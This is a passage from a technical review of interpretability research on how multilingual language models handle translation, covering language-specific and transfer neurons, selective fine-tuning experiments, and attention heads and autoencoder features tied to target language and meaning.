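Kojima and colleagues also combined the intervention with a prompt that named the language. Llama 2 then wrote German 99% of the time, up from 96%, but its BLEU score fell from 32.8 to 24.4. For Japanese, BLEU fell from 24.3 to 19.7. Since nearly all the outputs were already in the right language, the lower scores reflect worse translations. This is probably because the intervention sets each neuron to the same value at every token, which erases any information the neuron normally carries about particular words. *Language Arithmetics* (2025)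 instead adds a neuron's average activation for the target language to its current value, and describes this as less destructive.

When the prompt requested one language and another language's neurons were forced to activate, the output was usually in the requested language. When the prompt requested German, the model produced the other language at most 3% of the time. The exception was activating Chinese neurons when the prompt requested Japanese. The model then produced Chinese 96% of the time, with a BLEU score of 14.9 against the Chinese reference. In Llama-2-7B, Chinese and Japanese share more neurons than other language pairs do.

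Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, extended the method to 18 languages and six models. They report that the most effective settings steered the model to the target language more than 90% of the time on average, but the test was lenient. They gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as one about the capital of Ireland, and compared the probabilities of the answer in two languages. Any shift towards the target language, however small, counted as a success. By this measure, even setting the English neurons to zero moved Indonesian sentences towards English in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

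Their tests of reasoning and knowledge are more informative about meaning. Amplifying a language's neurons did little for understanding, changing average accuracy on tasks in that language by between −0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Amplifying a different language's neurons lowered accuracy on XWinograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, by 3.4 to 7.2 points. These results are consistent with *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024), which attributes general comprehension and reasoning to neurons that are not language-specific.

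### Neurons that move the state between languages

If a model processes meaning mostly with other neurons, its language-specific neurons may convert text into and out of a form that all languages share. In Tezuka and Inoue's 2025 account of this idea, the early layers move a sentence from its own language's region of the model's state into a shared region close to English. The middle layers process its meaning there, and the last layers move the result into the output language's region. They call the neurons that cause these movements "transfer neurons".

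Researchers tested the three-stage picture by running the same 1,000 sentences in five languages through Llama-3-8B and plotting the model's state at each sentence's last token. The languages formed separate clusters in the early layers, moved together towards the middle and separated again at the end. The fit wasn't perfect, because Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, and Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the other languages.

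They then measured how far each neuron moves the state towards a target region:

1. For each layer, they average the states of many sentences to find the region's centre. For the Japanese region, they use Japanese sentences. For the shared region, they use Japanese sentences and their English translations.
2. They take a Japanese sentence's state just before the feed-forward layer and compute its cosine similarity to the centre.
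3. They add the contribution of one neuron and compute the similarity again.
4. They average the change over all sentences.

score = average of [cos(state + activation × output vector, centre) − cos(state, centre)]

For example, let the state be (1, 0) and the centre (1, 1), which gives a similarity of 0.71. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and the output vector (0, 1) changes the state to (1, 0.5). The similarity rises to 0.95, so the neuron scores 0.24 on this sentence.

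Type 1 transfer neurons are those in layers 1 to 20 that move the state most strongly towards the shared region. Type 2 neurons are those in layers 21 to 32 that move the state towards a particular language's region, and most of them are in the final layer. Tezuka and Inoue selected 1,000 of each type per language.

The ablation described in the first section switched off type 1 neurons and sharply reduced the extra similarity of translated sentence pairs, which is good evidence that these neurons matter for bringing languages together. But in Llama-3-8B, it also greatly changed the average state for Japanese sentences. After Tezuka and Inoue switched off the Japanese type 1 neurons, that state at layer 20 had a cosine similarity of −0.02 to its normal value, so it pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Switching off the Dutch type 1 neurons had nearly the same effect on Japanese sentences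 (0.05). In Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse-8B, two other open models, the corresponding similarities all stayed above 0.8.

Llama's performance on tasks also fell sharply. Its accuracy on MMLU-ProX, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, dropped to zero in Japanese, Korean and French, from 20%, 21% and 27%. Random guessing would do better, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. When Tezuka and Inoue asked it to write longer texts, it produced gibberish. The losses in the other models are easier to interpret. In Japanese, for instance, Mistral's accuracy fell from 17.5% to 7.2% and Aya's from 26.5% to 16.9%, while removing random neurons lowered either model's accuracy by less than half a point.

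A test with short factual questions fits the theory less well. Tezuka and Inoue used questions that the model normally answered at least partly correctly, and scored the word overlap between its answers and the reference answers from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the score fell in Llama-3-8B.

| Neurons switched off | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
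| Random | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Italian lost the most and Korean the least, and Italian also lost the most in Mistral and Aya. This is not what we would expect if these neurons mainly carried a language to a shared region near English, because languages far from English should then need them most. However, scoring by word overlap may work differently for Japanese and Korean.

Switching off type 2 neurons separated language from meaning most clearly. Llama wrote a suitable email in English when asked in Japanese to apologise for a missed deadline. Mistral did the same when asked in Italian to complain about damaged goods. Aya answered a Japanese question about climate change in Chinese, and a Korean question in a mixture of Korean and Japanese. In these cases the model still processed the request and produced a relevant answer, but in the wrong language.

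These were selected examples, however. Many of Llama's other outputs were gibberish, and Mistral and Aya became more repetitive. Tezuka and Inoue judged 50 texts per language themselves, using machine translation for languages they didn't know, but they don't report how many of the texts switched language. They also didn't ask the models to translate.

### How specific are transfer neurons to one language?

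Tezuka and Inoue measured what share of the variation in a neuron's activation depends on whether the text is in the target language. The table shows the average shares for Llama-3-8B. A share of 1 would mean that language explains all the variation.

| Neurons | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, top 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Type 2, top 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
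| Type 2, top 10 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

Type 1 neurons hardly distinguish the target language from others, except in Japanese. This can happen because a neuron that pushes every text in the same direction scores highly if that direction leads to the shared region. The strongest type 2 neurons are much more specific to the target language, and Tezuka and Inoue think some of the language-specific neurons in earlier studies were type 2.

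The sets for different languages also overlap. The Jaccard index divides the number of neurons that two sets share by the number that appear in either. It is 0.75 for the Dutch and Italian type 1 sets, so they share about 857 of their 1,000 neurons. Even Japanese and Dutch have an index of 0.39, or about 560 shared neurons. For type 2, the index is 0.51 for Dutch and Italian and 0.23 for Japanese and Dutch. Switching off the "Dutch" type 1 neurons therefore also switches off most of the "Italian" ones.

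### Neurons that are quiet in English

Counting how often a neuron is active misses differences in how active it is. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full range of a neuron's gate values in each pair of languages:

overlap = ∫ min(p_A(v), p_B(v)) dv

Here p_A and p_B are the distributions of the value v in languages A and B. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For each neuron, the method splits seven languages into two groups whose distributions overlap as little as possible. In Llama-3.1-8B, it keeps the neuron if no pair of languages from different groups overlaps by more than about 0.40. It then labels the neuron by the smaller group. The method found 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for groups such as Chinese and Japanese.

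To remove a neuron's language signal, the study replaced its gate value with that value's average over the other languages. On average, this more than tripled the model's perplexity in the target language and left perplexity in the other languages almost unchanged. Shifting random neurons in the same layers by equally large amounts, relative to their normal variation, raised perplexity by only about 1%. This control is stricter than switching off random neurons because it rules out the size of the change as the explanation.

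The measured effect of removing English neurons depends on how they are removed. The 61 English neurons that LAPE selected had almost no effect on English text. Replacing the values of the 188 that the new method found made perplexity more than four times as high, but setting them to zero raised it by only about 1%. Their average value was 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages, so zero is close to their normal value in English. Most of these "English neurons" respond to the other languages and are nearly inactive on English text.

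The study then tried to switch the output language by changing two sets of neurons at once. It set the source language's neurons to their average activation over other languages, and the target language's neurons to their average activation for the target language. For the comparison with LAPE, it set the source neurons to zero. The table shows the average percentage of outputs in the target language for Llama-3.1-8B.

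| Switch | LAPE neurons | Single-language neurons | Single-language and shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| From other languages to English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| From other languages to Chinese | 65.2 | 13.7 | 76.2 |
| From English to other languages | 0.5 | 58.9 | 86.5 |

Switching to English is a weak test, since these models often fall back on English anyway. The new method did far better at switching out of English, which is harder. Suppressing the English neurons mostly means raising their values to those typical of other languages. In a further experiment that supports this reading, English neurons with a negative average on English text produced a switch in 75% of cases, compared with 15% for those with a positive average. Chinese requires the shared neurons because 93% of the Chinese neurons the method found also belong to other languages, mainly Japanese. With both single-language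 and shared neurons, switching out of English worked 95% of the time in Qwen3-4B but only 60% in SmolLM3-3B.

The steering experiments used a program to identify the output language and scored nothing else, so a fluent French text on the wrong subject would count as a success. The 86.5% figure therefore measures control over the output language, not how much of the source's meaning survived.

The same study has some evidence about meaning from a reading test called Belebele. The model read a passage and a question, and the option it gave the highest probability counted as its answer. All the options were in the same language, so the model couldn't fail by writing in the wrong one. The unchanged model scored 47.0%, where guessing would give 25%. Replacing the values of a language's neurons lowered accuracy in that language by 4.9 points on average and left accuracy in the other languages about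 the same. Language-specific neurons therefore contribute to understanding text in their language, though the model kept most of its ability without their usual values.

Testing what these neurons contribute to translation requires changing a language's neurons while the model translates, and scoring the output's meaning even when it comes out in the wrong language. Kojima and colleagues came closest with the prompts that named German and Japanese, but they forced the neurons on and never switched them off. *Translation Heads* (2026) studies meaning and language separately outside the feed-forward layers, by steering one set of attention heads for translation and another for language. According to Tezuka and Inoue, *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) found that fine-tuning only language-specific neurons was not enough to improve a model's performance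 across languages.

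## Does training only selected neurons improve translation?

Besides forcing neurons on or off in a finished model, researchers can test what neurons do by training them. If a set of neurons gives a model its ability to translate, then training only those neurons should improve translation without much harm to other abilities. Several methods have achieved such improvements since 2024. In one of the best-controlled comparisons, however, training the same number of randomly chosen neurons helped translation almost as much.

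### What can a gain from training show?

Training changes a neuron's weights, which determine what it responds to and what it adds to the residual stream, so a neuron that had nothing to do with translation can learn to contribute. Training other parts of a model can work too. According to *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning just 64 attention heads matched fine-tuning the whole model. An improvement shows that the trained parts can learn to translate, but other parts may have handled translation before training.

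Researchers often compare their method with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter. This is a weak comparison because full fine-tuning can overfit a small data set, and many ways of restricting training will then do better. In *Let's Focus on Neuron*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned all of Llama-2-7B-chat and looked for the neurons, which they define as rows of a weight matrix, whose weights had changed direction the most. Then they returned to the original model and trained only those neurons, which held 9% of the parameters. With 20,000 English–Chinese sentence pairs, this gave a BLEU score of 28.70, compared with 22.22 for full fine-tuning. But LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and selects no neurons, reached 27.15, about three quarters of that gain.

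The exact choice of neurons also made little difference. When Xu and colleagues repeated the search on a second set of 20,000 sentence pairs, only 68% of the selected neurons were the same. The two selections gave almost the same BLEU scores, 28.57 and 28.46, when trained on the second data set.

### Separate neurons for each language pair

Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, worked with systems built only to translate, each covering many languages. The systems were transformers with an encoder and a decoder. Their neurons use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so each neuron is either active or off. The method has three steps:

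1. Run sentences for one translation direction, such as English to German, through a trained system. For each neuron, count the sentences in which it is active on at least one token.
2. In each layer, keep the neurons with the highest counts until they account for 95% of the layer's total.
3. Continue training the system, with each direction using only its own neurons.

Suppose a layer has four neurons with counts of 50, 30, 16 and 4. The first three account for 96% of the total, so the method keeps them and drops the fourth.

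In the real systems, the 95% threshold removed only about a quarter of the neurons, so the "specialised" neurons for a translation direction make up most of the layer. Lower thresholds gave worse results.

The sets overlapped more for related languages. Arabic and Hebrew shared many neurons despite their different scripts, and Maltese shared many with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed much of its vocabulary. The overlap between languages grew from layer to layer in the encoder and shrank in the decoder. Tezuka and Inoue described a similar movement into and out of a shared region in general models.

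On IWSLT, a small data set with eight languages besides English, the method raised BLEU by an average of 1.7 points for translation into English and 0.3 points for translation out of English. Some of the gain for translation into English may come from using a smaller network, because removing three layers from the original system also improved translation in that direction, though it made translation out of English worse.

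Tan and colleagues then used EC30, which has 61 million sentence pairs in 30 languages, and added a control that used a random 70% of the neurons for each translation direction. The table shows the average change in BLEU.

| Neurons used | Into English | Out of English | Languages with little data | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | +1.1 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Random | −0.9 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

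The selection clearly matters, but the comparison with random selection doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the system also leaves out the unselected neurons when it translates. A random choice removes some neurons that a language pair uses all the time, while the selection removes only those it rarely uses, so the random version is more damaged before training starts. Training for every translation direction also continued to update the attention heads and the neurons' output vectors.

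The method probably helps by reducing interference, where training on one language overwrites what the system has learned about another. In translation from English into five languages with plenty of data, the ordinary multilingual system scored 3.7 points lower than systems trained on a single language pair. With separate neurons, the gap fell to 1.9 points.

Leng and Xiong found signs of interference between tasks in Llama-2-7B. When they trained the model on three text-generation tasks together, it did best if they updated only 50% of the neurons, whereas updating more neurons always helped when they trained it on one task at a time. Training only some neurons can therefore help even if no small set of neurons is responsible for the skill.

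### Shared and language-specific neurons

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *LANDeRMT*, applied selective training to a general language model, BLOOM-7B1. They chose the four layers where the average activation changed most from one layer to the next. Within these layers, they gave each neuron a score for each language:

score = |activation × gradient|

The gradient is the rate at which the model's error changes as the activation changes. The product of the activation and the gradient estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero, as in the work of Leng and Xiong. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.03 has a score of 0.06.

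In each layer, the 90% of neurons whose scores varied least between languages were labeled "language-general". The other 10% were labeled "language-specific", and each was assigned to the language where its score was highest. The procedure labels 10% of the neurons as specific however similar the scores are.

For English-to-French translation, the method trains and uses the general neurons and those assigned to English or French. A routing step scales the input to each group according to the groups' total scores. The printed formula scales each group's input by the other group's share, which may be a mistake.

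The table shows BLEU scores after training on 200,000 sentence pairs for each of ten translation directions.

| Parts trained | English to French | French to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.58 | 18.88 | 6.14 | 22.02 |
| Whole model | 29.13 | 28.15 | 20.87 | 25.52 |
| All parameters in the four layers | 27.63 | 27.12 | 22.81 | 24.28 |
| Language-specific neurons only | 22.27 | 21.46 | 16.18 | 23.16 |
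| Language-general neurons only | 28.15 | 27.83 | 23.52 | 25.08 |
| Both groups, with routing | 31.91 | 30.55 | 22.47 | 28.11 |

Training only the general neurons worked slightly better than training everything in the four layers, by 0.5 to 0.8 points. This suggests that much of what the model learned about translation was in neurons that all the languages use.

The comparison with the specific neurons is unfair, though. There are nine times as many general neurons, and each language gets only part of the specific 10%. Training also updated the general neurons on all ten translation directions, but the French neurons only on the two that involve French. The specific neurons did rather well for their number. From English to French, they produced 31% of the general neurons' improvement with at most a ninth as many neurons. A fairer test would also train a random 10% and a random 90% of neurons,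 but Zhu and colleagues report neither.

The full method's advantage is also hard to interpret. From English to French, it scored 3.76 points higher than training the general neurons alone, a gain Zhu and colleagues attribute to routing. But the full method also trains the specific neurons, and they don't report a version that trains both groups without routing. From English to Chinese, the full method scored 1.05 points lower than training the general neurons alone.

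Some of the improvement may not reflect better translation ability. The untrained model scored 22.02 from Chinese to English but only 6.14 from English to Chinese. It may often have replied in the wrong language or kept writing after the translation, a known problem with such models. Training can correct these errors without improving the model's knowledge of either language.

The same neuron can also work differently for different languages. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, one for each direction between English and four Indian languages. The copies mostly activated the same neurons. Gain and colleagues then merged the weights of the four copies that translate out of English. The best merged model averaged a BLEU score of only 3.6, while the separate copies averaged 18.2 on their own languages. Merging the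 four copies that translate into English worked better, with an average of 22.1 compared to 32.6 for the separate copies. Fine-tuning had apparently changed the same neurons in incompatible ways across the copies, especially when the copies translated into different languages.

### Do selected neurons beat random ones?

Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, made the comparison missing from LANDeRMT. They used LAPE to find neurons for 12 languages with relatively little training data, such as Welsh, Maltese and Nepali. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found 1,150 to 6,020 neurons per language. They trained only these neurons, on up to 100 million tokens of ordinary text in each language. As a control, they trained equally many random neurons. The table shows averages over the 12 languages, with BLEU scores in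 the first four rows and accuracy in the last.

| Test | Untrained | Random neurons | Language-specific neurons | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES, into English | 28.82 | 30.95 | 31.37 | 11.44 |
| FLORES, out of English | 11.62 | 15.84 | 16.57 | 9.29 |
| OPUS, into English | 19.59 | 24.52 | 24.34 | 10.67 |
| OPUS, out of English | 13.32 | 16.93 | 17.23 | 7.71 |
| General knowledge and common sense | 63.08 | 58.82 | 63.01 | 25.50 |

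Training random neurons produced 92% of the improvement in translation, but it lowered accuracy on the general tests by about 4 points, while training the language-specific neurons left it almost unchanged. This is probably because a neuron that is active mainly on Welsh does little on English text, although Gurgurov and colleagues did not include English when they selected the neurons. By the test at the start of this section, selecting language-specific neurons helps preserve other abilities but improves translation little more than choosing neurons at random.

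The training text contained no translation exercises. The model probably became better at reading and writing the 12 languages, and could then make more use of its existing ability to translate.

A newer study found a much larger advantage over random neurons. In *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained 1% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to improve translation across domains such as law, medicine and film subtitles. The average BLEU score rose from 39.3 to 45.0 for German to English and from 23.1 to 27.1 for Chinese to English. Training a random 1% lowered the scores slightly, to 38.6 and 22.7. LAPE, used here to find domain-specific neurons, did no better than random selection.

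Jiang and colleagues first scored each neuron by activation times gradient, as in LANDeRMT, and then kept the neurons whose scores were most informative about the domain of the text. When they skipped the second step and trained the 1% of neurons with the highest scores, the average for four German domains was about 43, the same as for random neurons. With both steps, it was 51. LANDeRMT's score alone was therefore not enough to find useful neurons in this experiment.

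The second step casts doubt on Jiang and colleagues' claim that these "consensus-aligned" neurons hold translation knowledge common to all domains. A neuron that matters equally in every domain carries no information about the domain, so it would get the lowest possible score in that step. The selected neurons are more likely to be sensitive to subject matter or style, which would explain why training them helps with legal and medical texts.

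The two studies' results for random neurons may also differ because the studies used very different amounts of data. Jiang and colleagues trained the selected and random neurons on only 2,000 examples, which may be too few for training random neurons to help.

### Does the training carry over to other languages?

*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* tested whether training a language's neurons on English examples improves the model's performance in that language. The task, XNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in three languages after training on 100,000 English examples.

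| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Those of the tested language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Random | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

The lack of any benefit is unsurprising, because the experiment also trained the attention layers, and training those was probably enough for the model to learn the task.

This result is consistent with the gains in translation, because the translation studies trained on text in the languages they tested, while this one used only English examples and didn't test translation. It is evidence against the idea that a language's neurons hold a general skill that training in English could strengthen. Gurgurov and colleagues point out that the study covered only three languages, which they consider to have plenty of data, and that it trained the neurons through LoRA instead of changing their weights directly.

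The null result may also be partly due to how the neurons were selected, since the study relied partly on LAPE. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used a selection method that found neurons that each had about five times as much effect on the model's predictions in their language as the neurons LAPE found. Training those neurons would be a stronger test.

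## Which other parts of a language model carry translation?

Training selected neurons sometimes improved translation only slightly more than training random ones, so feed-forward neurons may not be the best place to look for translation ability. Researchers have also found attention heads that locate the next source word, and both heads and sparse autoencoder features that trigger translation or determine the output language. Knowledge of the two languages seems to be spread more widely through the model.

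### Heads that match words across languages

An attention head can take more information from some earlier tokens than from others. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If A is followed by B in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues identified these heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, measuring how well a head attends to the right earlier token (prefix matching) and how much it raises that token's probability (copying).

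In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, one induction head in layer 7 also worked across languages. The researchers gave the model an English sentence about a temple, followed by its French and German translations. At each point in a translation, the head tended to attend to the word in an earlier language whose meaning came next. Its attention moved through the earlier sentence roughly in order, but jumped where the word order differed.

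The translation head scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, while a head that copied text literally scored 0.75 and 0.89. The translation head was good at finding a word but poor at repeating it, which suits translation because repeating the source word is usually wrong. It also didn't always directly raise the probability of the correct translation, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. They call their examples anecdotal, and they did not ablate heads in their largest models.

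In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found heads in various models that map source tokens to target tokens. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system that uses such heads to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. Its developers used GPT-5-mini to match each translated word to its source word. They scored every head of a Gemma model by how often the source token it attended to most was the right one, and kept the best eight heads for each language pair.

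The system drafts a translation and uses these heads to decide which words to accept. In 78 test cases, 8% of the heads' attention from drafted words went to parts of the source that the system treated as not yet accessible, compared with 1% for accepted words. Although the heads were chosen for alignment, 81% of their attention from drafted words went to parts of the prompt outside the source text.

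### Tracing the translation of a single word

After the model finds the source word, it still has to produce the translation. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this step in Llama-2-7B, using words that are a single token in both languages. A typical prompt gives the English word "cloud" and the label "中文" (Chinese), and the model should continue with the Chinese word. The comparison prompt replaces the label with the word "Nothing", so it no longer calls for a translation.

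They used path patching, a version of activation patching that follows an effect along a chosen route:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the translation prompt again, but give one head its activation from the comparison prompt.
3. Hold the other components at their normal values, so that the change reaches the output only along the route under test.
4. Measure how much the score of the correct word changes.

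Fewer than 5% of the attention heads changed the score by more than 1%. Most were in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. The method may partly explain this pattern, because holding other components fixed can hide an early head that works by changing later ones. Translation directions that shared a source or target language had more than 60% of their important heads in common. Opposite directions, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese, had over 70% in common.

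The researchers then replaced the activations of the important heads with their averages over the comparison prompts. Accuracy in translating English words into Chinese fell sharply as they replaced more of these heads' activations, but changed by at most about 2 percentage points when they did the same to random heads. Some of the important heads attended mainly to the source word, some to cues such as the language label and the colon, and some to neighbouring tokens.

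Feed-forward layers also mattered, mainly later in the model. Those in layers 0 to 14 had almost no effect on the correct word's score, while important ones after layer 15 changed it by more than 5% and the final one by as much as 70%. The final layer's large effect is less surprising because no later layer can compensate for a change to it. Zhang and colleagues tested each feed-forward layer as a whole, and each contains 11,008 neurons, so the result doesn't show whether a layer's effect comes from a few neurons or thousands.

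Zhang and colleagues also compared what each feed-forward layer added to the residual stream with the stored vectors for words. When the model translated "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, the additions in layers 16 to 26 were most similar to the English word, and this similarity declined in later layers. They suggest that the model uses English as a bridge, as Tezuka and Inoue's account of a shared region close to English would predict, but the example covers only one word.

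### What does tuning the heads show?

As noted in the earlier comparison of training methods, fine-tuning 64 heads matched fine-tuning the whole model. Zhang and colleagues also trained an equally large set of random components, which makes the result easier to interpret. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Direction | Untrained | Whole model | Selected heads | Random parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
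| German to English | 24.8 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 |
| Russian to English | 20.2 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 23.7 |
| English to Chinese | 17.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 26.4 |
| English to German | 13.0 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 22.7 |
| English to Russian | 12.8 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 15.8 |

Training the selected heads beat training the whole model in five of the six translation directions. It also barely changed the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (45.9 before training and 46.0 or 46.2 after), whereas training the whole model lowered it to 42.6 or 40.2. But training randomly chosen parts preserved the MMLU score just as well and produced 57% of the selected heads' average gain in translation, so much of that gain came simply from training on translations. Choosing the right heads still clearly helped, and by more than choosing language-specific neurons did in the experiment by Gurgurov and colleagues.

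The number of heads trained to get these results is uncertain. The main comparison lists 0.27 billion trained parameters, which the paper equates with 64 heads in one table and 128 in another. In a separate test of Chinese-to-English translation, training only eight heads raised BLEU from 15.6 to 18.7, about half the gain from training 64.

When the researchers trained Llama 2 on another billion tokens of ordinary text, the set of heads that mattered for English-to-Chinese translation changed considerably, but fine-tuning on translations changed it very little. They conclude that pretraining shapes the model's core translation ability and that fine-tuning only adjusts it.

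### Separating the target language from the meaning

Replacing "Chinese" with "Nothing" removes both the name of the target language and the cue to translate. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues separated the two, using whole sentences. They tested Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama models of several sizes on 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back.

Their normal prompt had no instructions. It showed five sentences with their translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. They then corrupted the examples in two ways:

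- To remove the target language, they replaced each example translation with a correct translation into some other language. The examples still showed that the output should match the source in meaning.
- To remove the match in meaning, they replaced each example translation with an unrelated sentence in the target language. The examples still showed which language to write.

Next, they ran the model on a corrupted prompt and replaced one head's activation with its average over normal prompts. The head's score was the change in the log-probability of the correct next token:

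Δ = log p(correct token, head restored) − log p(correct token, corrupted prompt)

For example, if restoring a head raises the probability of the correct token from 2% to 10%, Δ is log 5, or about 1.6. When the output is a whole sentence, it isn't obvious which token to use for measuring Δ. The researchers chose the point in the reference translation where the model's predictions under the normal and corrupted prompts differed most. Measuring at the first token instead usually identified similar heads.

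Only about 5 to 10 attention heads had a markedly larger effect than the rest, and they were mostly the same in all translation directions. Lasnier and colleagues call the heads that restore the target language "language heads" and those that restore the match in meaning "translation heads".

The top 5% of heads of each kind had a Jaccard index of 0.13, so each set shared about 23% of its heads with the other. Two random sets of this size would share only about 5%, so some heads seem to contribute to both subtasks, though the sets are mostly separate.

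The same analysis helps explain the earlier word-level results. In Llama-2-7B, four of the five most important heads that Zhang and colleagues reported for English to Chinese were language heads. The eighth on their list was a translation head, and the first had almost no effect in the new tests. Many of the heads found with the word "Nothing" therefore probably reflected the missing language name. *Focusing on Language* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) also reports language-specific heads in three other models, along with heads that serve languages in general. Liu, Song and colleagues used the language-specific heads to reduce answers in the wrong language.

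### Switching the two sets on and off

Lasnier and colleagues then gave the model a sentence with no examples, instructions or named language. For each selected head, they averaged its output over normal translation prompts and added this average to the residual stream at every generated token. In Gemma-3-12B, steering about 1% of the heads of each kind produced translations about as good as those the model produced when explicitly told to translate between two named languages. Steering only one kind of head worked poorly.

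They also tested whether the model needs these heads even when it has an explicit instruction. Setting the heads' outputs to zero caused different failures depending on the translation direction.

| Heads removed | From English into other languages | From other languages into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and the model mixes several languages in one sentence | Quality declines gradually, and the output stays in English |
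| Translation heads | Quality declines gradually, with repeated source text and poor translations | Quality collapses, although the output stays in English |

Removing 1% of the language heads was enough to stop the model from keeping to a target language other than English. The researchers attribute the difference between English and other target languages to the model's mainly English training, which makes English its default, so it needs the language heads mainly to write in other languages. The results into English are the clearest evidence for a separate role in preserving meaning, because the output was still in English but the translation failed.

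Removing random heads did much less damage, but these heads came from the whole model. Random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter control.

### Do the heads carry the sentence or the task?

The steering vectors are averages over other sentences, so they are the same for every source text and can't contain the meaning of the one the model is translating. The model must read the source and find the right words by other means, while the vectors make it use that ability.

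The vectors from the translation heads also worked across translation directions. When Lasnier and colleagues combined a language vector from one direction with a translation vector from another, the quality barely changed. In Gemma-3-12B, the top translation head's average outputs in different directions generally had cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9. The top language head's average outputs were similar mainly when the target language was the same.

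Projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues did with neurons, revealed a similar difference in a smaller Gemma model. The French language vector favoured tokens such as "French" and "Quebec", and the Swahili one favoured "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The translation vectors favoured tokens in many scripts, with no obvious connection to a language. Wolof was the main exception to the transfer between directions, probably because the model writes it poorly.

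Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, used a comparison that comes closer to the content of the sentence. They kept the instructions, languages and examples the same and changed only the source sentence. Their measure was how much more probable a reference translation became after the right source than after a different one:

M = log p(translation | right source) − log p(translation | other source)

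To find the attention heads behind this difference, they used a fast approximation based on derivatives to estimate the effect of swapping each head's activation between the two prompts. They swapped activations only at the last token before the translation begins. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most important heads were in layers 13 and 14, and some ranked among the top 20 in all 56 directions between eight languages. The top ten had 5.2 times as much effect as in a control where neither source matched the translation, and a similarly larger effect than in a control where the model only had to copy the sentence.

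For each target language, Brinton and colleagues then replaced each of the ten most helpful heads' outputs with its average. BLEU fell in all eight languages, roughly twice as much as when they did the same to ten random heads from the same layers. The choice of heads mattered, but about half the drop could have come from averaging almost any ten heads in those layers.

Removing the same heads also made the model worse at telling right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions within a single language. It had a smaller effect on judgements of grammar. These heads therefore matter for more than translation. Brinton and colleagues think the model reuses parts it already needs for reading and writing in one language.

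### Features that start a translation

Sparse autoencoder features offer another way to look for the signal that makes a model translate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, searched for such features in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small model trained to follow instructions. For each layer, they used an existing autoencoder with 16,384 features. They narrowed these down in three steps:

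1. With 98 English–Chinese sentence pairs, they kept features that were active in at least 60% of the prompts at the last source token, the name of the target language or the last prompt token. This left 1,004 features.
2. They forced each feature's activation to a high value and recorded the resulting change in the reconstructed state. This change is the feature's influence vector.
3. They kept features whose influence vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as those of other features in their layer. This left 45 "translation initiation" features.

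For the last step, they scaled all vectors in a group to length 1 and calculated how well a single line fits them:

consistency = largest eigenvalue of (UᵀU / n)

Here U is a table of n vectors, one per row. Two vectors score 1 if they point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.9.

An autoencoder feature always adds the same output vector to the reconstruction, multiplied by its activation, so forcing the activation to a high value moves the reconstruction in the same direction for every sentence. A high score therefore shows that several features have similar output vectors. Wu and colleagues take it as a sign that the features do the same job in different contexts, but only experiments on the model's translations can show what the features do.

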